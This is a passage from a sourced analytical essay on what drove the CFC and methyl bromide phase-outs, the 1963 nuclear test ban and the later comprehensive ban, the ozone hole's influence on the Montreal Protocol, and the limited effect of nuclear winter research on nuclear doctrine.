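ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in Germany made the same chemicals as DuPont, but they had kept their spray-can customers, and no European regulator threatened them as the EPA threatened DuPont. Benedick says they wanted to preserve their market dominance and put off the cost of switching. Company executives often served on official delegations, and during the talks the Americans came across a European Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. Benedick was the Europeans' opponent in those talks, but Maxwell and Briscoe also found them reluctant. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes, and they would accept only a limit that let their output grow.

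Once the treaty made the decline of CFCs certain, each company backed the timetable that suited its investments. ICI concentrated on HFCs and tried to convince the British government that an early switch to them was feasible. DuPont and Atochem also expanded production of HCFCs such as HCFC-22, which still do some damage to ozone. Hoechst was moving out of bulk chemicals, and CFCs made up only about 0.5% of its turnover. In 1989 it set a 1995 deadline for ending CFC production, and it stopped a year early.

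By the early 1990s the Europeans, apart from France, were pressing for an early end to HCFCs and the United States was resisting. DuPont had asked for limits on CFCs, but it opposed limits on HCFCs, with which it had planned to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand. It warned Congress that even the possibility of such limits would discourage investment. In 1992 American negotiators won permission to use HCFCs in air conditioning for large buildings until 2030.

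Judging from these decisions, producers support controls when some strong firms among them expect regulation whatever they do and also expect to gain from the replacement. DuPont expected to gain only if the rules also bound its foreign rivals.

### Methyl bromide: the same treaty without a winner

Methyl bromide is a poisonous gas that farmers used to sterilise soil, and it destroys ozone. Governments added it to the Montreal Protocol in 1992 and later agreed that rich countries would stop using it by 2005. American strawberry and tomato growers therefore had good reason to expect regulation. But they had nothing to gain from a replacement, because a grower who treats the soil differently still sells the same crop, which may cost more to grow.

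Growers far outnumbered CFC producers, so we would expect them to be weakly organised, on Olson's argument, unless they had some way of making members pay. They did have a way. California's strawberry growers, for example, fund a commission through a levy that state law makes compulsory.

The treaty exempted uses of CFCs only if they were essential to society and had no good alternative. The growers' lobbyists obtained a looser test for methyl bromide, according to a 2026 essay by the researcher Florian Jehn. A country could ask for an exemption if a ban would cause "significant market disruption". In 2005, when the ban was supposed to take effect, the United States received exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, and American growers kept receiving smaller ones until 2016. Jehn writes that research before the ban had found methyl bromide fairly easy to replace, and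 that the predicted disruption never came.

Methyl bromide came under the same treaty as CFCs, with the same members and the same kind of expert panels, so the treaty's general design cannot explain the difference. Organised users could also delay the phase-out of CFCs. American carmakers pointed out that 140 million cars had air conditioning that needed CFCs, and the US government asked DuPont to keep producing CFCs for an extra year. In both cases, opposition slowed the phase-out but did not stop it.

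### When the product is the whole business

CFCs brought in only 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987, whereas an oil or coal company earns most of its money from the product that climate policy would restrict. Jehn argues that such companies resist much harder because they would have little left without that product. The chemical companies that lost the market for CFCs were also well placed to win the market for substitutes, but when wind or solar power replaces coal, someone other than the coal company usually gains.

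In 1989 oil, coal, electricity and car companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose mandatory cuts in greenhouse gases. In 1996 it commissioned a study of the cost of the deep cuts proposed by small island states. Before the 1997 Kyoto conference, it also backed a $13 million advertising campaign that attacked the treaty for exempting developing countries. In public the coalition stressed doubts about the science. The New York Times reported in 2009 that the coalition's own technical advisers had written in 1995 that the potential effect of human emissions on climate could not be denied.

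The coalition's influence is hard to measure. State Department briefing notes for a 2001 meeting with the coalition said that President Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of its input, but officials have a reason to flatter visitors. BP and DuPont left the coalition in 1997, Shell in 1998 and Ford in 1999, and it disbanded in 2002.

Some large companies later asked for binding limits. In 2007 BP's American arm, DuPont and General Electric, which sold wind turbines, formed a coalition with environmental groups to call for a national cap on greenhouse gas emissions. Federal controls then looked likely, and the companies wanted a say in their design. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a cap, but it stalled in the Senate. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the coalition in February 2010, as the bill's prospects faded.

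## Why were atmospheric nuclear tests banned while underground tests went on?

The governments that wrote the rules on nuclear testing also produced the hazard. By 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had set off hundreds of nuclear explosions, and none meant to stop developing weapons. Yet after ten days of talks in Moscow that year, they agreed to end testing in the air, in space and under water. Public fear of fallout helps explain why they gave up those tests in particular. But people had been afraid for years, so fear alone can't explain why the agreement came in 1963 or why it left out underground tests.

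### How fallout reached children's bones

Rain and snow gradually bring fallout to the ground. One of its most hazardous components is strontium-90, which behaves chemically like calcium. Plants absorb both from the soil, cows eat the plants, and both pass into milk. A child who drinks the milk builds the strontium into growing bones and teeth. About half the strontium-90 in people's diet came from milk, according to the *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet for the public by the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and citizens in St. Louis. Strontium-90 takes about 28 years to lose half its radioactivity, and its radiation can reach the bone marrow, where blood cells form.

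Bone slowly replaces its minerals, but the crown of a tooth keeps the strontium it contained when it finished forming, so it is a record of what the child was drinking at the time. In *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, Rosenthal worked out how strontium-90 in the crown relates to strontium-90 in milk for bottle-fed children in St. Louis. About 32% of an incisor's crown forms before birth, when the mother's body filters out most of the strontium. That part has about 0.29 times as much strontium-90 per gram of calcium as the milk on sale. The other 68% forms after birth, at about 0.8 times the level in milk. The weighted average is 0.32 × 0.29 + 0.68 × 0.8, or about 0.64, close to the 0.63 that Rosenthal reports for the whole crown.

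The same pattern appeared in Finland, which never tested a bomb. *Strontium-90 in deciduous teeth in Finland* reports that the strontium-90 level in children's teeth rose and fell almost exactly with the level in cow's milk and was highest in children born in 1963 and 1964.

These measurements showed that people had been exposed to fallout, but not whether it had made them ill. Estimates of the illness came decades later and are still rough. In a 1999 study, the US National Cancer Institute attributed between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers to radioactive iodine from the tests in Nevada. In 2002 another federal estimate put American cancer deaths from worldwide fallout at about 15,000.

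### The Baby Tooth Survey

In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in the journal Nature that governments collect baby teeth to track fallout. In December the St. Louis committee took up the idea. Volunteers handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, appeals ran on children's television, and each donor received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". Parents recorded when and where the child was born and whether the child had been bottle-fed. Using federal grants, a laboratory at Washington University sorted the teeth by these details and by tooth type, crushed them in batches and measured the strontium-90. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) reports that the survey had collected about 320,000 teeth by 1970.

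Louise Reiss, the physician who ran the survey, published its first results in Science in November 1961. *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* drew on 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. It showed that teeth and bones take up strontium and calcium in the same ratio, so researchers could use shed teeth to estimate strontium-90 in children's bones, which they could not remove for testing. Among bottle-fed children, those born in late 1954 had about three times as much strontium-90 in their incisors as those born in late 1951. Rosenthal's laboratory later extended this series of measurements.

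| Children born | Strontium-90 in incisors (picocuries per gram of calcium) | When those teeth began to fall out |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1951 | 0.188 | About 1957 |
| Late 1954 | 0.588 | About 1960 |
| 1958 | 3.46 | About 1964 |
| Late 1963 to early 1964 | 10.6 | About 1970 |

*Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) reports the survey's best-known result, that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. The ratio is very sensitive to the starting figure, which was close to zero, and a 1969 calculation put the increase between 20-fold and 80-fold. The survey's result can't have influenced the treaty, because children born in 1963 did not begin to shed their baby teeth until about six years later.

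### Did the teeth persuade Kennedy?

Many popular accounts say the St. Louis baby tooth survey influenced President Kennedy's decision to sign the test ban treaty. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) says the survey "ultimately persuaded" him to sign. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth* page, which introduces a new health study of the donors, says Kennedy cited the findings when he signed.

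Kennedy held his view of fallout before the survey had any results. In April 1960, about a year and a half before Reiss's article, he said in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at Wisconsin Association of Student Councils* (Kennedy, 1960) that any amount of radiation, however small, harmed someone. Strontium was already a subject in politics, too. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, had called it "the most dreadful poison in the world".

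Kennedy gave the fullest public statement of his reasons for the treaty in a televised speech on 26 July 1963, the day after negotiators finished it. *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kennedy, 1963) lists four: less tension with the Soviet Union, less fallout, fewer countries with nuclear weapons and a slower arms race. Kennedy spoke of children with cancer in their bones and leukemia in their blood, and conceded that the numbers might seem statistically small, but he did not mention teeth or strontium.

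Alvarez and Mangano write that the survey's results went to Kennedy's science adviser, who discussed them with the president, but they cite no source for this. Mangano also directs the organisation that now owns the teeth. Alvarez and Mangano quote an account of Kennedy gazing silently out of the window after learning that rain carried fallout to the ground. The account is good evidence that fallout troubled him, but it does not concern the tooth survey. Kennedy's officials also had their own data. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission had secretly collected more than 1,500 samples of human tissue from around the world, many from dead children whose parents had not consented.

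The survey probably had more influence on the public and the Senate. Eric Reiss, a physician and Louise Reiss's husband, told senators in August 1963 that the build-up of fallout in people was a critical reason to approve the treaty. Barry Commoner, a biologist who helped organise the campaign against testing, remembered parents flooding the Senate with letters. He thought senators were impressed that these parents could spell "strontium 90" and explain why it was dangerous. But Commoner had reason to think well of the campaign, and the treaty already had public support. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) appeared a week before the Moscow talks opened. Years of publicity about fallout, including the survey, may have helped to produce that support, but nobody has separated the survey's effect from that of the other publicity.

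### Why agreement came in 1963

Britain and the United States proposed a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but the Soviet Union did not accept one until July 1963. American parents' fears can't explain why the Soviet government changed its mind.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a better candidate, because it frightened both governments and came between the last refusal of a partial ban and its acceptance. In his speech on the treaty, Kennedy put reduced tension first and reminded viewers that he had spoken to them three times when war was close, over Laos, Berlin and Cuba. But the crisis doesn't explain why the treaty allowed underground tests, since a ban on all tests would have been a stronger gesture of peace.

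Fear that nuclear weapons would spread to more countries was a real motive but had little influence on the result. At a news conference on 1 August, Kennedy called China a potential menace worse than any since the Second World War, according to Real Time 1960s, a website that retells the decade's news by date. China refused to sign the treaty and exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere fourteen months later.

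Soviet motives are harder to establish. The Soviet Union had just completed a large series of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, so it could pause without losing much. Its quarrel with China had become public, which gave it less reason to avoid a deal that China opposed. The partial ban also did not require it to admit foreign inspectors, as a ban on all tests would have.

### Tests that other countries could detect

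Disagreement over inspection had held up the talks for years. An explosion in the air releases radioactive debris that drifts across borders, where other governments can collect it, but most of the debris from an underground explosion stays in the rock. Its seismic waves do travel abroad, but in the early 1960s experts often could not distinguish a small test from an earthquake without visiting the site. Real Time 1960s recounts that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, would not accept such visits. The negotiators therefore left underground tests out of the ban.

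An atmospheric ban removed the visible fallout and was easy to police, so the treaty's scope fits both explanations. An earlier American offer helps distinguish between them. In 1960 the United States proposed banning atmospheric tests and any underground test that registered above seismic magnitude 4.75, according to a press-conference transcript published by ICAAD, a human rights group. Large underground tests caused little fallout, but the United States was willing to ban them because it thought instruments could detect tests above that limit.

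Kennedy told viewers in 1963 that the treaty "prohibits only those tests that we ourselves can police". It therefore needed no inspectors or international body. This explains how it could last for more than 60 years without a verification mechanism.

### The underground substitute

The treaty also suited the three governments because it let them carry on testing underground. The United States had contained its first nuclear explosion underground in 1957, so the substitute for atmospheric tests was already in use when the treaty was signed. The main CFC replacements, by contrast, were not yet on sale in 1987.

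Kennedy's government relied on this to win over sceptics. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, assured senators that the treaty would maintain American nuclear superiority, according to Real Time 1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara's Senate Testimony Today*. When the Senate debate opened in September, Kennedy agreed to reassure Congress that American weapons development would continue, NZPA-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate* reported. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

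Allowing underground tests also made the ban easier to enforce, because it left governments little reason to cheat. Kennedy admitted that a test millions of miles away in space might escape detection. But a government that wanted to try out a new warhead could do so legally and at lower cost underground on its own territory. A secret test in the atmosphere or in space would have risked the treaty for little gain.

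Underground tests were an imperfect substitute because they could not match the largest explosions in the air or show how a blast high in the atmosphere would affect missiles and radar. Kennedy accepted the limit on size because the United States had chosen smaller, more mobile weapons over the giant bombs the Soviet Union had tested.

He also predicted that the treaty would "radically reduce" testing, but it did not. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, about three quarters of them underground, and the United States conducted most of its tests after 1963. The treaty moved testing underground, where it did much less harm to the public. It worked as a remedy for fallout, apart from the French and Chinese tests, but did little to slow the development of weapons.

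### Why a full ban took until 1996

The conditions that had made the first agreement easy did not apply to a ban on underground tests. Fallout had largely stopped, and the St. Louis campaigners had turned to other kinds of pollution. The first agreement had let countries move their tests underground, but a ban on underground tests would have left them nowhere to test. Detection also remained a problem. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. One of the articles in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes how arguments about Soviet cheating held up that treaty in the Senate into the Reagan years.

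Progress toward a comprehensive test ban came with the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. Formal negotiations began in Geneva in 1994 and ended in August 1996 without the required consensus. Supporters then took the treaty text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September, according to *30 years later* (2026), an account by IPPNW, an international doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons.

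By then weapons laboratories were developing a partial substitute for nuclear tests. They were learning to check warheads with computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. This fits the idea that governments give up a practice once they have another way to get most of its benefit. But the superpower rivalry collapsed in the same years, so the two causes are hard to separate.

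The 1963 treaty needed only three ratifications to take effect. The comprehensive treaty needs ratification by 44 specific countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

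The delay is due partly to the lack of a substitute and partly to this rule, which lets a single country block the treaty. With a lower threshold, the treaty would have entered into force years ago, but it still would not have bound the United States, Russia or China.

### Nuclear testing in late 2026

Only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon this century, most recently in September 2017. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered American tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary quickly denied that any nuclear explosions were planned, and none had taken place eleven months later.

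Self-interest helps keep the United States from testing nuclear weapons. It carried out more than half of all nuclear explosions and has the most data from them. Specialists quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) say that if it resumed testing, other countries would follow and could catch up. Laboratory substitutes for testing have also improved. *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (nuclear-news, 2026) describes a fusion plant that a company is building in New Mexico, which should expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast by the end of the decade. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, has nonetheless called for new tests to learn how well modern technology would withstand an attack (Bolt, 2026, *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear Weapons Again*).

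The current dispute is about explosions too small to identify from abroad. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a weapon underground on 22 June 2020, which China denies. The CTBTO runs the treaty's monitoring network, which can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, and detected all six North Korean tests (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026). On the day of the alleged test, the network recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart. Floyd said they were far below the 500-tonne level and that the data could not establish their cause. Satellite images were also inconclusive, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

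Disagreement over foreign inspectors kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. The later comprehensive treaty allows short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but only once it is in force. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) urges the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their old test sites in the meantime. According to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026), American officials were pressing China for such visits in October 2026.

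## Did visible signs of harm make the difference?

Parents in St. Louis had physical evidence of fallout, since a laboratory could find strontium in a baby tooth, but the ozone layer is invisible and starts about 12 kilometres up. The order of events makes it doubtful that the hole over Antarctica, discovered in 1985, was the reason governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later, at least in its first version. Many accounts still treat it as the reason. ADST, which publishes American diplomats' oral histories, writes that concern over the hole "spurred countries" to reach the agreement.

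### Seen, measured or modelled

People use "visible harm" for quite different kinds of evidence. Anyone can see a lake without fish or a burnt town. Strontium in teeth, lead in blood and thin ozone over Antarctica can be detected only with instruments. The evidence for nuclear winter comes only from models, as did most of the case against CFCs until the mid-1980s.

A measurement is usually more convincing than a forecast, but it may not show what caused a change or whether the change has hurt anyone. When scientists first reported the ozone hole, they could not answer either question. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that during the talks there was no evidence that more ultraviolet radiation was reaching the ground. The few measurements available showed a decrease.

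### How scientists found the hole

Models in the early 1980s predicted that ozone would decline worldwide by only about 1% a decade, so slowly that instruments would not detect the change for years. Nobody expected a collapse over one continent. But at Halley, a British station in Antarctica, the spring ozone layer had been thinning since the late 1970s. By 1984 it was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported the decline in May 1985 in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. They saw no change in air circulation and suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic atmosphere unusually sensitive to chlorine.

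*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), an account from inside NASA, says that the agency's software flagged very low satellite readings from October 1983 and that the team noticed them as soon as it processed the data in mid-1984. This contradicts a popular story, which Benedick repeated to the Senate in 2005, that the satellites had missed the hole because their computers rejected such readings as errors. The team checked the readings against the American station at the South Pole, which had reported normal ozone, about twice the satellite values. The station's values were wrong because its operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument, as RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, explains. Correct data arrived in October 1984, and in December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August.

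Farman was less forgiving, saying in an interview quoted on the same site that NASA had been flagging about 70% of its October data while nobody looked. The accounts conflict on how alert NASA was, but they agree that it had the readings well before the public heard of them. A Japanese scientist had also reported low ozone over another Antarctic station at a 1984 conference, but hardly anyone noticed.

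Satellites added a picture of the ozone loss. At the August 1985 conference in Prague, NASA scientists showed a map on which the loss covered all of Antarctica. Sherwood Rowland, one of the two chemists behind the 1974 hypothesis, passed a copy to the New York Times, which printed it on 7 November. According to RealClimate, the accompanying article was the first public use of the word "hole".

### What caused it

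At the end of 1985, scientists still had three possible explanations for the ozone hole. Chlorine might be destroying the ozone, air naturally low in ozone might be rising from below, or the loss might follow the solar cycle. If either of the last two was right, banning CFCs would not close the hole.

A chlorine atom destroys ozone by taking one of its oxygen atoms, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide. Further reactions free the chlorine to start again, so one atom can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules. If this was happening on a large scale, air that had lost its ozone should contain high levels of chlorine monoxide, which the other proposed causes would not produce.

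In August 1987, a 160-member expedition set out from Punta Arenas, in southern Chile, to investigate the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole (Zurer, *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole*). A converted spy plane carried instruments into the hole. On 23 August they measured a sharp rise in chlorine monoxide south of 65°S, but ozone stayed level because the reactions that destroy it need sunlight, and the sun had barely returned after the polar winter. By 16 September, ozone was low wherever chlorine monoxide was high. NOAA's *Research Overview* calls that day's data among the most compelling evidence that CFCs were responsible for the hole.

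Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the same day.

### What the negotiators had in front of them

Tuck (2017), the expedition's project scientist, writes in *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on* that the expedition's results had an immediate impact on the Montreal meeting. Tuck may have known of informal reports from the earlier flights. But the best data came too late, and Benedick says the expedition announced its preliminary results about two weeks after the Montreal Protocol was signed.

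In *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, the NOAA scientist Daniel Albritton summarised what scientists told the negotiators. They had not agreed on what caused the ozone hole, so nobody "put [it] on the table as a rationale for the protocol". They also had not agreed on whether ozone was falling elsewhere. Satellite readings suggested a larger loss at high latitudes than the models predicted, but the sensors drifted, and dust from a 1982 volcanic eruption may have distorted one set of ground measurements. Some scientists thought six or seven years of data were not enough to establish a trend.

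The case for the treaty therefore rested on models. They predicted that if CFC emissions kept growing by 3% a year, the world would lose about 10% of its ozone in less than 75 years. Freezing emissions would hold the average loss to 2% or less, but the loss would vary with latitude, from under 1% at the equator to 4% at 40°N (roughly the latitude of New York) and as much as 7% at 60°N (roughly that of Oslo). Albritton thought this was perhaps the most telling point, because losses that large were well outside natural variation and only a substantial cut in emissions would prevent them. Consistent with this forecast, Robert Reinstein, Benedick's deputy at Montreal, told ADST that the Nordic countries and New Zealand were especially concerned.

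### Did the hole matter anyway?

Reinstein also called the discovery "one of the big events affecting the negotiations". But Benedick described the treaty as preventive action against theoretical dangers, and said that most scientists at the time considered the hole an anomaly. Both men had taken part in the negotiations and were speaking years later. Benedick had some reason to stress the foresight of a treaty he had negotiated, while Reinstein didn't attend a negotiating session until April 1987, so he can't tell us much about how the talks began. Their accounts are compatible, since negotiators could have worried about the hole while leaving it out of their formal arguments.

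Maxwell and Briscoe, in their history of DuPont's decision on CFCs, conclude that the Antarctic ozone hole was "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one". In 1982 and 1983, the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, and pressure for new rules faded. In the spring of 1986, while scientists still disputed the cause of the hole, environmental groups demanded immediate cuts in CFCs, and the head of the EPA said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the image of a hole drew attention that a declining trend never could have.

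CFC production was growing again around the time the ozone hole was discovered, so no one can separately measure the effects of the two on the Montreal talks. Albritton names the growth in production, and the 10% ozone loss it implied, as a very strong motive for the talks. That growth would have been a motive even without the hole.

It is easier to show that the ozone hole did not start the process. In 1975, ten years before its discovery, Oregon banned CFC sprays and New York State required warning labels on them. The federal ban followed in 1978. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention, the framework treaty for the Montreal Protocol, in March 1985, two months before Farman and his colleagues published their findings. These governments were acting on theory, though sprays were easy to give up and the convention required no cuts in CFCs.

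The hole had its clearest effect after the treaty. In March 1988 the panel concluded that CFCs were to blame for the hole, which alarmed people and also changed the calculation of how far emissions had to fall. The models behind the treaty had predicted neither the hole nor the extent of the losses elsewhere, so they were probably underestimating future losses too. The hole had appeared once chlorine over Antarctica passed about two parts per billion, and the level was now three and rising. Stabilising it would have made the hole permanent, so governments had to bring it back down to two, and a 50% cut in CFCs was no longer enough. Bhartia and McPeters concede that the hole arguably had no direct influence on the signing in 1987, but they have no doubt that it helped persuade the public and policymakers to accept the full phase-out.

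### A shield with a hole in it

In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar offers an explanation of why the ozone hole caught the public's attention and climate change did not. Most people have little time for science they don't need, but they take in a new threat more easily if it resembles something they already know, which Ungar calls a bridging metaphor. As Vice's *Finding the right metaphor for apocalypse* explains, the ozone layer resembled the shields that protect the starship in Star Trek. Everyone who had watched such a programme knew what happened when the shield failed. The ozone threat also seemed immediate and touched everyday life, since people could put on sunscreen or stay out of the sun. Ungar argues that climate change lacked both a familiar metaphor and this immediacy.

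The argument fits the 1970s fairly well, when Americans gave up spray cans to protect a layer they could not see. It also implies that the idea of a shield was enough for them to grasp the threat, even without a hole. But people can remember an image and still misunderstand it. *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change* (Meira Cartea, 2016) reports that eight out of ten Spaniards think the ozone hole is the main physical cause of climate change.

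A more serious problem is that public concern often doesn't lead to policy. According to an article from Dialogue Earth, Americans were no more worried about ozone in the late 1980s than they later were about climate change, although the polling is patchy. The article also cites Paul Burstein's research on 36 policies, which found that Congress acted in the direction of public support only half the time. Opinion had much more influence when the public opposed a measure than when it was in favour. If that is right, the shield metaphor may have helped ozone policy mainly by keeping opposition low, and it can't by itself explain why ozone produced a strong treaty and climate change did not.

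### Does extreme weather change minds?

Many people have now lived through heatwaves, floods or fires that scientists link to climate change, so if visible harm creates support for policy, researchers should be able to detect the effect.

In *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (2019), Peter Howe and three colleagues reviewed 73 papers on the question and found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect of local temperatures and extreme events on opinion. The studies were hard to compare because they defined both weather and opinion in different ways. Studies that ask people to report their own experience have a further weakness, since someone already worried about the climate may be more likely to remember a summer as unusually hot.

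Votes are better evidence than survey answers. *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger, 2020) uses the timing of Californian wildfires to estimate how a nearby fire affected later votes on costly climate-related measures. Support rose by 5 to 6 percentage points among people living within 5 kilometres of a recent fire. The effect was close to zero beyond 15 kilometres, and in strongly Republican areas it was close to zero even near a fire. A change of that size could decide a close vote only if many voters lived near fires.

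*Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna et al., 2025) combined a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries with data on how many people each kind of extreme weather had affected. People who blamed climate change for extreme weather were more likely to support climate policy, but exposure to most kinds of extreme weather did not predict support. This is a correlation, and the causation may run the other way, because people who favour climate policy may be readier to blame climate change for a flood. But the finding agrees with the Californian result, where fires changed votes mostly in places where people already accepted that the climate was changing.

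The ozone hole, too, had its firmest effect on policy after scientists had established its cause. Evidence of harm seems to speed up action that has already begun, if people accept what caused the harm, and it may affect when a stalled negotiation resumes. The ozone and climate cases give little reason to think that such evidence is needed to start action or is enough to finish it.

Waiting for visible signs of harm to the ozone layer would have allowed lasting damage. Benedick points out that chlorine over Antarctica had risen to more than three times its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion before the ozone layer showed any effect. By then, the chemicals that would keep the hole open for decades were already in the air.

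## Why has nuclear winter not changed nuclear doctrine or arms control?

Nuclear winter would result from smoke rather than radiation. The largest fires in burning cities could carry soot into the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out. Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which lifts the soot higher, so it could stay up for years and spread around the world. The ground below would cool and rainfall would decline. The 1983 study predicted near-darkness and freezing temperatures for up to several months, especially in the interiors of continents, after almost any of the wars it modelled. Later research moderated the most extreme predictions. But even 1–2°C of cooling could badly damage food supplies, according to *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2023). Recent models predict cooling of that size after a war in which India and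 Pakistan explode 100 bombs about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

### How much soot, and how high?

Scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the climate. They disagree about how much soot burning cities would produce and how much of it would rise that far. For a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, university researchers have usually assumed that about five million tonnes would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, modelled the fires themselves and found that nearly all the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it. Researchers at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that smoke from areas with little fuel would soon wash out, while smoke from areas with a lot of fuel would cool the surface for several years.

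Small disagreements about each step in estimating soot can multiply into a very large one. Suppose the high and low estimates differ by a factor of three for each of four quantities: the amount of fuel in a city, the share that burns, the soot from each tonne burned and the share of soot that reaches the stratosphere. The highest estimate of soot in the stratosphere is 81 times the lowest (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). A range that wide could include both a severe nuclear winter and a barely noticeable one.

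Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee ran no models. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, from a single explosion to a war with 2,000 warheads, because many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, more than now exist. It found that researchers know much less about what would burn in a city than in a forest, and that most models of rising smoke leave out moisture and clouds. It concluded mainly that scientists had done too little modelling and had not tested their models enough. It recommended that different teams run the same scenarios and compare results. Ross (2025) notes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the committee mostly avoided saying which of the conflicting studies was more credible.

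### What the Pentagon told Congress in 1985

Congress had also responded early to the finding, with a defence law that required the Pentagon to assess the science and explain what it meant for nuclear strategy, targeting, arms control and civil defence. The defence secretary answered with a 17-page report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985).

The scientific half of the report is fairly balanced. Weinberger accepted that the basic account of smoke and cooling was roughly right, but wrote that nobody could predict the size of the effect "even in gross terms". A new Pentagon-funded study had estimated 30 to almost 300 times less smoke from wildland fires than the 1983 study had. Weinberger also quoted the National Academy of Sciences' 1984 conclusion that severe effects over much of the northern hemisphere were "a clear possibility".

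On policy, Weinberger argued that the finding strengthened the case for what the government was already doing.

- *Deterrence.* Some people thought the fear of nuclear winter would itself keep the Soviet Union from attacking. Weinberger disagreed, because the United States could not know what Soviet leaders believed about the climate or how it would affect them in a crisis.
- *Modernisation.* Newer weapons were more accurate, so they could destroy the same target with a smaller explosion and start fewer fires. Weinberger wrote that possible climatic effects made it more urgent to buy them.
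- *Arms reductions.* The administration had proposed cutting each side's ballistic missile warheads by about a third, to 5,000. But Weinberger thought that any cuts achievable soon would do little to reduce the consequences of a war in which both sides used most of their remaining weapons.

Weinberger expected more from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme to develop defences against missiles. He suggested that even a simple defence might protect the climate better than any arms cuts the Soviet Union would accept. He also cited the finding to oppose proposals to freeze the development of new weapons, since a freeze would have stopped the trend towards smaller explosions.

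He acknowledged that the government had adopted these policies before anyone was studying the climatic effects. His reasoning could still be right, since smaller explosions away from cities would probably produce less soot. But Congress had asked how the finding would change policy, and the answer was that it would not change policy for the time being.

### The same finding, opposite conclusions

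Rueter and Kalil reviewed the wider debate in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* (1991) and found that people on both sides had reacted as Weinberger had. Hawks used nuclear winter to argue for limited nuclear strikes, new weapons that would do less environmental damage, and missile defence. Doves used it to argue for arms control, complete disarmament or mutual assured destruction, in which each side deters the other from attacking by being able to destroy it. Rueter and Kalil called the debate theological and found more flexible thinking only in a third group, which they called the "pragmatic Center".

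Both sides could use the finding because it did not address their main disagreement, which was whether a nuclear war could stay limited. A climate model can estimate what happens after 500 cities burn, but not whether leaders would stop after the first five explosions. People who think a war could stay limited can therefore cite nuclear winter as a reason to build weapons that would burn fewer cities, while those who expect any nuclear war to spread to cities see little point in such weapons and can cite it as a reason to have fewer nuclear weapons.

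By the end of the 1980s many strategists had lost interest in nuclear winter. Rueter and Kalil list several prominent books on nuclear strategy and defence from 1989 and 1990 that do not discuss it, including Weinberger's memoir of his years at the Pentagon.

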